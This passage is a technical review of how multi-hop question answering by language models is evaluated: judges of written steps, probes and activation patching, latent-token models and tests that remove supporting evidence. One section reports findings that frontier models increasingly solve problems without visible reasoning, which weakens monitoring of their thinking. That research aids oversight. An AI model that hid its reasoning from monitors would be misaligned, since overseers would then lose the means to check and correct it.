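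Overthinking was most common on MuSiQue, with rates from 36.7% for Claude to 61.7% for the distilled Qwen 7B model. Yadav and colleagues conclude that overthinking causes wrong answers, and that it almost always led to one on the two easier benchmarks. But on 2WikiMultiHopQA they labelled between 19.1% and 41.2% of each model's responses as overthinking and described nearly all the answers as correct, so most of the overthinking responses must have reached correct answers. Where overthinking and wrong answers occur together, a hard question could cause both.

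### Whether the statements connect

A list of well-supported statements may still not lead from the question to the answer. Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, give the example of a question about who owns the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme. The model's explanation covers four points:

- Steve Stevens played the guitar on the theme.
- Stevens released an album called *Atomic Playboys*.
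- Warner Bros. Records is in Burbank.
- Warner Bros. Records belongs to Warner Music Group.

The model then answers "Warner Music Group", but nothing in the explanation connects Stevens or his album to Warner Bros. Records.

Their method, LogicScore, looks for such gaps without a gold chain. A language model splits the explanation into short statements. The method then starts from the benchmark's answer and searches backwards, moving from one statement to another whenever they share an entity, until it reaches an entity in the question. It computes three scores:

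Completeness = 1 if the search finds a path, otherwise 0

Essentiality = (number of statements on the path) / (number of statements in the explanation), or 0 if there is no path

Determinateness = 1 if another language model, given only the question and the explanation, arrives at the original model's short answer, otherwise 0

These are some of the averages on 1,605 MuSiQue questions, in percent. The last column is essentiality divided by completeness, which is the average essentiality of explanations that have a path.

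| Model | Determinateness | Completeness | Essentiality | Essentiality where a path exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | 96.48 | 60.83 | 37.30 | 61 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 94.10 | 59.21 | 38.98 | 66 |
| Claude-4.5 | 89.66 | 63.88 | 27.13 | 42 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 65.96 | 28.55 | 12.35 | 43 |

Claude produced complete paths more often than Gemini, but its essentiality is much lower because its complete explanations contained more statements that were not on the path (last column).

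For Gemini, the second model could recover the short answer from 94.10% of the explanations, but only 59.21% had a path. At least 34.89% of the explanations therefore revealed the answer without connecting it to the question. Some of these may be explanations of wrong answers, because determinateness is measured against the model's own answer, whereas the search for a path starts from the benchmark's answer. An explanation of a wrong answer may never mention the correct entity, and then it can't be complete. Determinateness is also easy to achieve, since an explanation that just states the answer will usually pass.

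Yan and colleagues caution that a connected path does not show that one statement entails the next. Suppose a model explains which currency Inés Valdor's home country uses by writing that she once exhibited in Portugal and that Portugal uses the euro. The statements share an entity and lead from Valdor to the euro, so completeness is 1, even though exhibiting in Portugal is not evidence that she comes from there.

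LogicScore agrees fairly well with people as a measure of connection. On a sample of 100 responses, its completeness scores overlapped with human judgements by 91.48% on MuSiQue and 97.87% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 84.21% and 81.82% for a language model that judged the explanations directly.

### Checking each step before the next one

Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, check the steps while the model is still writing. The model that writes the chain is the generator, and a separately trained verifier checks its work:

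1. The generator proposes one step, which has to correspond to a single triple.
2. The verifier reads the question, the supplied passages and the chain so far. It either accepts the step or names the type of error.
3. If it finds an error, it explains the fault and suggests a correction. The generator then tries again, up to three times.
4. Once the verifier accepts a step, the generator moves on to the next.

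The error types cover repeated or irrelevant steps, facts that the passages don't support, invalid inferences and wrong conclusions. In one type, premature attribution, the generator skips a link in the reasoning. For example, it may look up when a director died before establishing that this person directed the film in question.

Kwon and colleagues tested five generators on 1,000 questions from each of the three benchmarks that Yadav and colleagues used. Average accuracy was 76.7% without verification and 85.6% with SAFE. When the generators checked their own steps instead, accuracy was 75.2%, lower than with no verification, which suggests that a model often misses its own errors or changes steps that were right.

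SAFE's accuracy is an answer-only metric, though, so it doesn't show how many of the right answers still had a faulty chain.

The study also found faults in the benchmarks. Before testing, Kwon and colleagues had a language model turn the gold passages into triples and look for a path to the recorded answer. It found none for 3.09% of the validation questions in HotpotQA, 7.16% in 2WikiMultiHopQA and 14.18% in MuSiQue. One question is about the nationality of the director of *3000 Nights*. The passage describes her as Palestinian, but the recorded answer is Lebanon.

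Some of the rejected questions were fine. In one, the passages clearly link a journalist to a peace initiative, the initiative to the newspaper group that sponsors it, and the newspaper to Karachi. The percentages therefore overstate how many questions are defective, but they are large enough to matter when an evaluator treats every departure from the gold chain as the model's error.

### Sound chains that fail the check

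A model can also reach the answer by a valid route that the benchmark's makers did not record. For the John Cecil question, it might find an article on the 5th Earl that lists his grandchildren. A strict comparison with the gold chain would mark this route wrong because it uses a different document.

Nguyen and colleagues' graph check would accept any valid path between the question and the answer, and LogicScore doesn't need a gold chain. This flexibility also lets in paths that connect the right entities for the wrong reason, such as the one involving Valdor's exhibition in Portugal.

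Exact matching, by contrast, may reject correct steps that are described differently. Kwan, Li and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *Video-MME-Logical*, which tests models on video puzzles such as following a ball hidden under moving cups. In one case, GPT-5.4 named the right cup but listed the wrong swaps. Their scoring requires the listed steps to match the recorded ones exactly.

Models also correct themselves, which complicates checking. Suppose a model writes, "Valdor comes from Portugal. No, that was her teacher. Valdor comes from Spain, and Spain uses the euro." The first sentence is false, but the answer doesn't depend on it. Such errors are common in the long traces of reasoning models. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps the earlier statements that each step draws on, found that 79.6% of erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer. Another 6.0% contributed to a final answer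 that was still correct.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) labels a step incorrect if later text has to correct a flaw in it, which is a sensible rule for single steps. The sentence about Portugal should fail under this rule, but the whole chain should not fail if the model abandoned that step. Evaluators can therefore report two rates, one for chains with any false step and one for chains with a false step on the route to the answer. They need a separate test to determine whether the model used the steps it wrote, even those on that route.

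### How judge errors add up

Language models that act as judges tend to accept wrong answers too often. *SLMJury* (2026) found that 60–65% of the errors made by its three best small judges came from accepting wrong answers. In some of the remaining errors, the judges rejected correct maths solutions that used unusual notation or methods.

Verifiers differ in their balance of false positives (faulty work accepted) and false negatives (sound work rejected). *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automated verifiers, cites one with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a set of maths problems. Another verifier, AceMath-7B-RM, had a false-positive rate of only 2.0% but rejected 39.2% of the correct responses.

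Judges fail in several ways that matter for multi-hop chains:

- They fill in missing links. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a model drew a conclusion from two facts without the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, but the language-model judges passed it.
- They accept steps that sound right. *C2-Faith* (2026) deliberately altered steps and found that the judge o4-mini caught changes to concrete mathematical content more often than changes to procedural wording.
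- They judge the answer instead of the steps. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes a judge that solved the problem again, confirmed the final answer and overlooked that the steps were in a scrambled order. A step check done this way is really another answer-only metric.

Judging one step at a time can help. In REVEAL, the model PaLM 2 scored 61.9 when it judged whole chains at once and 76.4 when it judged each step and combined the results. (The score is an average of F1 for correct and incorrect chains.)

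But small errors on single steps become large ones on whole chains. Suppose that a judge wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, and that its errors are independent. A sound chain of four steps passes only if the judge accepts all four:

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.815

The judge therefore rejects 18.5% of sound four-step chains and 33.7% of sound eight-step chains. These rates are lower if the errors cluster in the same chains, but they can't fall below 5%.

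Now suppose that the judge also accepts 20% of false steps. It passes a four-step chain with one false step if it misses that step and accepts the other three, which happens 17.1% of the time (0.2 × 0.95³). Suppose also that 80 of 100 right answers have a sound chain and 20 have a chain with one false step. The judge rejects about 15 of the sound chains and 17 of the faulty ones. An evaluator who trusted it would report that about 31% of the right answers had faulty chains, when the true rate is 20%. Nearly half of the rejected chains would be sound.

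If the judge's error rates are known, the evaluator can correct for them. Let a be the share of sound chains that the judge rejects and b the share of faulty chains that it accepts. Then

true rate of faulty chains = (reported rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

In the example, this gives (0.314 − 0.185) / (1 − 0.185 − 0.171) = 0.20.

To estimate a and b, people have to label both chains the judge accepted and chains it rejected. The sample has to come from the same models and questions, because a judge's reliability can vary widely. Yadav and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini sort responses into their seven categories, and its agreement with the human labels ranged from 46.6% for the distilled Qwen 7B model on MuSiQue to 92.6% for the distilled Llama 70B model on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Even the higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because calling every chain fully correct would have matched about 80%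 of the labels for most models on that benchmark.

The human labels can be wrong, and so can a stricter program used in their place. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a small language-model judge with a symbolic checker on 400 maths responses. The judge accepted 59 responses that the checker had rejected. After comparing the results with those of stronger judges, the paper attributed most disagreements of this kind to errors by the checker rather than leniency by the judge.

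## Finding intermediate steps that the model does not write down

Checking written steps can't cover reasoning that a model never writes down. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that these models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Its researchers rated maths problems by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. Without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The models that AISI had tested earlier solved problems rated at 6 minutes at most.

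AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and colleagues had found a slower trend than AISI's across 14 models and 43 benchmarks, though the figures are hard to compare because AISI's come from maths problems alone. Without written reasoning, the best of the 14 models, GPT-5.5, succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. The equivalent time for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. This trend will probably continue, because Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in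 *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without writing when their initial training has made them better at predicting text.

For a multi-hop question, this means that a model can be asked about Inés Valdor and write only "the euro". To find out whether it used Spain as an intermediate step, an evaluator has to examine the model's internal computations.

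### Projection, probes and patching

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes a vector, called a hidden state, which every layer updates. After the last layer, the model compares the hidden state with an output vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the best matches are its candidates for the next token.

Vocabulary projection makes the same comparison with a hidden state from some other point in the computation:

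score(w) = h · u(w)

Here h is the hidden state and u(w) is the output vector of token w. Sorting the scores ranks the words. If "Spain" comes near the top while the model processes the question about Valdor, the model has probably represented the country. Like the nearest-entity readout for knowledge graphs, this method can miss information that the vector holds in some other form. It also works less well for names that take several tokens.

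In *Towards Interpreting Language Models*, Sakarvadia (2024) used vocabulary projection on the outputs of attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, in GPT-2, a much older model. She compared prompts that name an entity, such as the Great Barrier Reef, with prompts that only describe it. Adding the missing name to the hidden states at the right layer often made the correct next word more likely, by up to 424%.

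A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some property of a hidden state, such as which country it represents. Probes can find information that vocabulary projection misses, but training them requires labelled examples. They may also pick up information that the main model never uses. Sakarvadia notes that researchers can test for this by changing the information the probe reads and checking how the main model's output changes. She cites work on a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes to read the state of the board from the model's hidden states. When they edited the hidden states to represent a different board, the predicted move changed as expected.

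Probes can also predict whether an answer is right. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split models' written reasoning at each point where it reached an answer to the problem, and trained a probe on the hidden state there. The probe's AUC is the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. For one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on the maths set GSM8K had an AUC of 0.82 on that set and 0.80 on another maths set, but only 0.56 on logic puzzles. An evaluator would have to retest such a probe on each new kind of question. These probes also score attempts at the whole problem, so they don't show which step went wrong.

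Activation patching tests whether the answer depends on a hidden state. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, give the example of a prompt about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands:

1. Obtain a hidden state that represents another country, such as China.
2. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt, but replace the hidden state that represents France with the one for China.
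3. See whether the answer changes to the renminbi.

Replacing the country or other intermediate entity in this way changed the answer as predicted in 85.35% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 97.29% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Changing the second relation from "official currency" to "capital" should produce Paris, but swaps of this kind succeeded in only about 56% of cases for Llama and 55% for Qwen. The evidence that these models use a separate, replaceable representation is therefore stronger for the entity than for the relation.

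### Two-hop questions without written steps

Researchers first had to establish whether language models combine facts internally, a process called latent reasoning. A correct answer to a two-hop question is weak evidence of this process, because the model may have used a shortcut.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues discuss the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could work out that the year was 1984 and then that the host was the United States. It could also give that answer because it often saw Johansson's name near "United States" in training, or because it guessed a common country. They therefore excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

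*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter test, in which models are trained on invented facts that could not have appeared together in any earlier text. The models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Success on this test is strong evidence of latent reasoning, but failure is harder to interpret because models may store facts from a short additional round of training differently from those they learned in their main training.

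Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, went back to real facts but combined them in unlikely ways. For example, one question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Greenblatt designed the questions so that always guessing the most common answer, or the most common intermediate value, would be right less than 5% of the time.

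| Model | Two-hop questions right (%) | Three-hop questions right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions. There is a small possibility that Gemini's scores are much too high, because its reasoning can't be switched off and Greenblatt used a workaround to suppress it.

The scores for Gemini and Opus come from prompts with the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without this filler, Gemini answered 46% of the two-hop questions and 18% of the three-hop ones correctly. The filler contains no reasoning steps and no information about Tesla or radon, but processing it lets the model do more computation before it has to answer.

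Greenblatt's score still measures only whether the final answers are correct. With most shortcuts ruled out, a high score makes it likely that the model found the intermediate value somehow, but it doesn't show where in the model that value was or whether the model used it to reach a particular right answer.

### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for a representation of the intermediate entity in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They prompted it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. If it reasoned in two steps, it should have represented Texas before answering.

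A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable approximation of the model using 30 million units called features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept. They traced which features influenced which others on the Dallas prompt and grouped those with related meanings. The groups formed a chain from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin.

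This chain described the approximation, so the researchers tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital mostly unchanged. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital but left the Texas features mostly unchanged. The researchers had chosen the groups of features before seeing these results, which makes it less likely that they fitted the labels to the outcome.

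For the main test, the researchers ran a similar prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model answered Sacramento. The prompt still mentioned only Dallas, so the change in features must have caused the new answer. In this case, the answer relied on an entity that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output.

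The model also had a shortcut to Austin besides the two-step route, so finding a real intermediate step doesn't mean that the answer depends on it alone. Some other replacements required a stronger intervention, particularly when the new entity was not a US state. The stronger the intervention, the less certain it is that the model works the same way without it.

Lindsey and colleagues present such cases as proof that a mechanism exists, and report that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method is useful for studying a mechanism, but an evaluator scoring a whole benchmark needs a readout that works on most questions.

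### Facts that the model knows but doesn't join

A model can answer that Dostoevsky was a citizen of Russia and that Moscow is Russia's capital, but still fail when asked for the capital of the country he was a citizen of. Biran and colleagues studied such failures in 2024 and, according to Yao and colleagues, found that the intermediate entity (Russia in this example) often emerged in layers too late for the model to use it for the second hop.

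Yao and colleagues continued this work with 82,021 two-hop questions from the same collection, leaving out those with known shortcuts. They looked for the intermediate entity at the end of the phrase that describes it ("the country that Dostoevsky was a citizen of") and at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. To read the hidden states, they used Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt so that the model describes the state's content in words.

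They sorted the questions into three groups. In all three, the model had answered both single-hop questions correctly. In the first group, it also got the two-hop question right. In the second, it got the question wrong but could answer some other question that passes through the same intermediate entity. In the third, it failed on every such question. The table lists how often the readout found each item in Llama 3 8B, in percent:

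| Item and place | Right | Wrong, but right on another | Wrong on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate entity, end of its description | 63.1 | 75.2 | 48.7 |
| Intermediate entity, last token | 67.8 | 59.8 | 17.7 |
| Second relation, last token | 66.9 | 49.0 | 28.1 |
| Correct answer, last token | 56.5 | 22.7 | 18.3 |

In the group where the model failed every time, the readout found Russia, or the corresponding entity in other questions, fairly often at the end of the description but rarely at the last token. When the entity did appear at the last token, it first appeared around layer 21 of 32, compared with layer 13 for questions the model got right. Yao and colleagues conclude that the entity usually fails to reach the position where the model would use it. In the middle group, it usually reaches that position, but they suspect the signal is too weak to trigger the second hop.

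They tested both explanations by patching. Copying the hidden state from the end of the description to the last token usually worked better for the questions that always failed. For the middle group, strengthening the state in place worked better. These results fit their account, but repairing an answer by adding something doesn't prove that its absence caused the original error.

The table also shows that the readout misses many answers the model is about to give. In the first column, the model was always correct, but the readout found the answer at the last token in only 56.5% of cases. It probably misses many intermediate entities too, so failing to find Russia is weak evidence that the model didn't represent it. Finding an entity also doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the readout found the intermediate entity at the last token more often in the middle group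 (63.7%) than when the model was right (52.9%).

The same gap appears when researchers edit a fact in a model. After they changed the baseball player Eddie Mathews's citizenship to British, the model could give the new citizenship but still named Washington as his country's capital. On one benchmark of edited facts, Llama 3 8B edited with ROME, an older method, correctly answered 86.8% of single-hop questions but only 17.6% of multi-hop ones. Yao and colleagues' method, CaKE, trains the model on small tasks in which the new fact is an intermediate step. With CaKE, the model correctly answered 90.6% of single-hop questions and 57.3% of multi-hop ones.

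### Models that reason in hidden states by design

In the models discussed so far, latent reasoning happens while the model processes the prompt, but other models have a separate stage for it. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studied two such designs, Coconut and CODI. An ordinary model takes each word it writes as its next input, whereas during this stage these models take their final hidden state directly, without writing a word. Each hidden state passed on this way is called a latent token, and the models in the study used six of them before answering.

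Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions. Coconut starts with written steps, and training replaces them with latent tokens in stages. CODI learns to reason in words and in latent tokens at the same time, and training brings a key hidden state in the latent version closer to the corresponding state in the written version.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe built each design on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. They tested the resulting models on arithmetic word problems (GSM8k-Aug) and on two logic datasets (PrOntoQA and ProsQA). The logic problems give a long list of rules about which categories contain which, then ask whether an invented creature belongs to a category.

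Before trying to read the latent tokens, they checked whether the models needed them. They stopped the latent stage after zero to five tokens and compared each answer with the one given after all six. On the logic datasets, the answer was almost always the same even with no latent tokens. Models that reasoned in words needed between 47% and 98% of their reasoning to settle on their answers.

That result is surprising because Coconut, using GPT-2 Small, had scored 98.0% on ProsQA, compared with 76.0% for a model that answers immediately. But Coconut had also learned from worked solutions, which the other model never saw. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained models that could answer immediately, after written steps or after latent tokens, with the same data for all three. On the logic datasets, latent tokens then changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points compared with answering immediately,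 so the earlier improvement had come from the training.

Coconut's developers projected its latent tokens on ProsQA, saw several candidate categories, and took this as a sign that the model was searching several paths at once. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the top candidate was already the final answer. A readout can therefore return sensible entities from hidden states that the model does not need.

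On the arithmetic dataset, all of the models needed at least some of their latent tokens to reach their usual answers, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe limited the rest of the study to that dataset. But the four models trained to answer in all three ways gained at most 5.9 points there from using latent tokens instead of answering immediately, and two of them did slightly worse with latent tokens. A model can depend on its latent tokens even if similar training could have taught it to manage without them.

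### Searching for the intended steps

One of the arithmetic problems is about Carmen, who takes 10 minutes over a crossword and 5 over a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The gold trace, the arithmetic version of a gold chain, is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe projected each latent token onto the vocabulary and kept the ten highest-ranked tokens. They then worked backwards:

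1. Check that the correct answer, 70, is among the top ten where the model gives its answer.
2. Look for 30 and 40 among the top tens of earlier latent tokens.
3. Look for the numbers that produce 30 and 40 earlier still, or accept them if they are in the question.
4. Count the trace as found if every step is there in the right order.

Many problems have several valid solutions, so the search counted as successful if it found any of the recorded ones. The baseline was how often the search found any of five traces chosen at random from other problems with the same number of steps.

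| Traces searched for | Found (%) |
|---|---|
| Gold traces, right answers | 65–93 |
| Gold traces, wrong answers | 24–36 |
| Random traces | 2–8 |

The ranges cover the four combinations of design and base model. The random traces rarely turn up, so looking at ten words per latent token does not reveal just any calculation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that the models probably solve these problems through the expected steps.

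The highest figure, 93%, is for Coconut on GPT-2 Small. It falls to 65% if the latent tokens must contain every number, including those already in the question. For the other three models, the figures fall from 65–71% to 8–17%. Those models generally store the results of their calculations but not the numbers that go into them. This is reasonable, since the question already supplies those numbers, but counting them as found makes the search easier to pass. A one-step problem would seem to pass automatically whenever the answer is right. A tougher baseline would combine numbers from the same question in the wrong way.

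Part of the gap between right and wrong answers arises because the search can succeed only if the correct answer is among the top ten at the end. Right answers always meet this condition, but only 46.5% to 56.0% of wrong answers did. Among the wrong answers that met it, the search must therefore have found a gold trace for between 43% (24/56) and 77% (36/46.5) of them, depending on the model. That is much closer to the rate for right answers. In the wrong answers with a gold trace, a false trace was stronger, so the model had represented the right steps but followed others.

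### Testing a trace with altered questions

An evaluator who has no gold trace can use a second method from the same paper, forward chaining. It takes the highest-ranked whole number in each latent token as the result of a step and lists the calculations that could have produced it. In Carmen's problem, 40 could come from 5 × 8 or from 30 + 10, where 30 is the earlier result and 10 is a number from the question.

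To choose between candidates, Dilgren and Wiegreffe change a number in the question and run the model again. If Carmen solves 9 sudokus, 5 × 9 gives 45, while 30 + 10 still gives 40. A latent token that now decodes to 45 supports the first calculation. They test each candidate step this way three times. They then link the verified steps backwards from the answer, and count the whole trace as verified only if every step is.

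These are the results for Coconut on GPT-2 Small, for problems that it answered correctly:

| Tests that each step had to pass | Answers with a verified trace (%) |
|---|---|
| At least one of three | 93 |
| At least two of three | 84 |
| All three | 67 |

The strict version may reject real steps, because the model can miscalculate the altered problem or solve it in a different order. The lenient version accepts a step even after two failures. The true share could lie anywhere between the results of the two versions, so an evaluator should report the threshold along with the score.

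For wrong answers, the share with a verified trace was up to 62 points lower than for correct answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps in these cases and is then more likely to miscalculate. If so, a missing trace could be a sign that an answer is wrong. But the method worked much less well for Coconut on the larger Llama model, where the share with a verified trace was up to 49 points lower than on GPT-2 Small. It also requires every number to be a single token and occur only once, which limited the test to 460 problems.

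Dilgren and Wiegreffe stress that neither method proves that the model uses the trace. Altering the question shows that a latent token changes as the proposed step predicts, but not that the final answer depends on that token, because the altered number can also affect the answer by another route. Testing for that dependence requires keeping the question fixed and changing the latent token. Cywiński and colleagues did this in 2025 for CODI on Llama 3.2 1B. On three-step problems, they found the first two results in the third and fifth latent tokens, and used activation patching to confirm that the model needed them.

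Intermediate steps may be harder to find in longer chains. Liang and Pan (2026), whose work Dilgren and Wiegreffe also review, found that CODI represented the intermediate values in tasks with fewer than three hops but left out the middle values in longer tasks.

How these models were trained also limits the result. Coconut and CODI were both trained on gold traces, so their latent tokens may be readable because training made them stand in for written steps. A model that developed latent reasoning during its initial training, without written solutions to imitate, would not have been trained this way and might not store 30 and then 40 in a form that matches the vocabulary. Wenquan Lu and colleagues (2025) studied a model that passes its hidden state through the same layers repeatedly. They found evidence against step-by-step reasoning of the written kind, and vocabulary projection became less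 meaningful as the number of passes grew.

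## Testing whether the answer depends on the steps

A model can write true, connected steps about Inés Valdor and still guess "the euro" from her name, so a valid chain does not show that the answer depends on the steps. To test for dependence, an evaluator changes something and checks whether the answer changes. Activation patching changes the model's hidden states, but the makers of commercial models seldom give access to them. Without that access, the evaluator can remove the evidence for a step from the text supplied with the question and ask again, or alter a step the model has written and let the model continue from there.

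### Removing the evidence for a step

*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) contains an early version of the first test. "DiRe" is short for "disconnected reasoning". In one example, the question is which country became independent when the Cold War started. A model should find the year, 1947, and then the country, India. But if only one passage gives a date for a country's independence, the model can answer "India" without looking up the Cold War.

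One way to test whether a model connects two supporting facts is to give it the text twice, removing a different one of the facts each time, and keep the answer it is more confident in. If that answer is right, the model did not need to see both facts together. XLNet, a strong model at the time, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but by this test only 17.5 of those points came from connecting facts.

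Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, apply a related test to current models. They start with the questions that a model answers correctly from the full text, then remove the evidence for one step at a time. Their Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR) is the average share of these removals that make the answer wrong:

BNR = (1/|I|) × Σᵢ [ (1/|Hᵢ|) × Σₕ (1 − Dᵢₕ) ]

Here, I is the set of questions that the model answered correctly from the full text, and Hᵢ is the set of steps in question i. Dᵢₕ is 1 if the model still answers question i correctly without the evidence for step h, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model got two questions right, one with two steps and one with four, and for each question, removing the evidence for only one of the steps made the answer wrong. The first question scores 1/2 and the second 1/4, so the BNR is 37.5%. Averaging within each question first keeps long chains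 from counting more than short ones.

An answer might also change just because the text is shorter or less coherent. As a control, Tao and colleagues deleted unrelated text of about the same length. They tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on 790 questions from MuSiQue and 300 from each of four other benchmarks. The table gives averages over the three models, in percent:

| Benchmark | BNR | Right with full text | Right with unrelated text removed | Right with one support removed |
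|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

The BNR is the percentage of initially right answers that become wrong after a removal, so it can differ from the drop in accuracy. On MuSiQue, accuracy fell by 22.0 points, from 87.4% to 65.4%, but the BNR is 27.4%. Part of the difference arises because the BNR leaves out questions that the model got wrong from the start, and 22.0 is 25.2% of 87.4. The rest arises because a removal sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one, which raises the accuracy after removal but doesn't affect the BNR. With a BNR of 27.4%, about 63.5% of all questions stayed right (0.874 × 0.726). Accuracy after removal was 65.4%, so roughly 2% of the questions seem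 to have changed from wrong to right.

Deleting unrelated text, as a control, also turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. On MuSiQue, it barely changed overall accuracy but made between 2.2% and 3.4% of the correct answers wrong. A few points of any BNR therefore probably come from ordinary instability.

One of the paragraphs that Tao and colleagues removed normally states the answer. If the models had always needed that paragraph and never any other, the BNR would have been about 41%, given the mix of two-, three- and four-hop questions. The actual BNR was only 27.4%, so the models must often have recovered the answer without that paragraph, despite being instructed to answer from the passages.

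FalseCoTQA and Plausible Distractors add false chains to the text to make shortcuts harder. Their BNRs are higher, but right answers still stayed right after more than half of the removals. The benchmarks can be compared only roughly, because their questions differ and so does the amount of text removed. The removed text was a whole paragraph on MuSiQue, but only the supporting sentences from one article on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA.

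### Rebuilding the questions

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the MuSiQue questions so that models would need the evidence for every step. One of their examples concerns a manuscript by a man's son and the museum where it is on display:

1. They replace the entities in the chain with invented ones. Alan Reed becomes Evan Hale, his son's manuscript becomes *Winter Letters*, and the museum becomes the Harbor Museum. A model can't remember where *Winter Letters* is on display, because the manuscript doesn't exist.
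2. They split some facts in two. One sentence lists *Winter Letters* under entry E7 of an exhibition catalogue, and another gives the Harbor Museum as the venue for entry E7.
3. They add complete competing paths. Evan's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is on display at the West Museum. To choose between the museums, a model has to know which manuscript the son wrote.

Competing paths are either strict or flexible. A strict path departs from the question only at the step under test, as when a relative translated a manuscript instead of writing it. A flexible path may also depart at a later step. Tao and colleagues fixed the final set of questions before running the removal tests, so they did not select questions for a high BNR. People who checked 100 of the rebuilt questions accepted 98.

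A smaller experiment on 73 questions measured what each change contributed. These are averages for the same three models, in percent:

| Version of the questions | Right with full text | BNR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Invented names and rewritten evidence | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| The same, with flexible competing paths | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| The same, with strict competing paths | 87.9 | 86.8 |
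| The same, with both kinds | 82.8 | 91.3 |

Using invented names more than doubled the BNR, which suggests that models had recalled many of the original answers from memory. But when the text had no competing paths, models still recovered the answer after about 42% of removals. If the text mentions only one museum with a manuscript, the model can choose it without knowing who wrote what.

On all 790 questions, the average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. The models still answered 68.5–83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly from the full text. The gain was about the same, at 66.6–69.7 points, on just the questions that a model got right in both versions. On 81 questions from another benchmark, FRAMES, the BNR rose from 6.6–8.1% to 88.9–89.9%.

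The models had also become more sensitive to deletions in general. They now lost 7.0–10.3% of their right answers when unrelated text was removed, up from 2.2–3.4%. This is still far below the roughly 94% they lost when the supporting paragraph was missing.

The rebuilt questions separate models more widely. The three models' scores spanned 2.6 points on the original MuSiQue questions and 15.0 points on the rebuilt ones. Tao and colleagues also created 216 questions with long texts, in the style of the LongBench v2 benchmark. Sixteen models scored between 58.3% and 72.2% on the source questions, a spread of 13.9 points. On the new questions, in the same multiple-choice format, they scored between 35.2% and 94.4%, a spread of 59.2 points, with Claude Opus 5 scoring highest.

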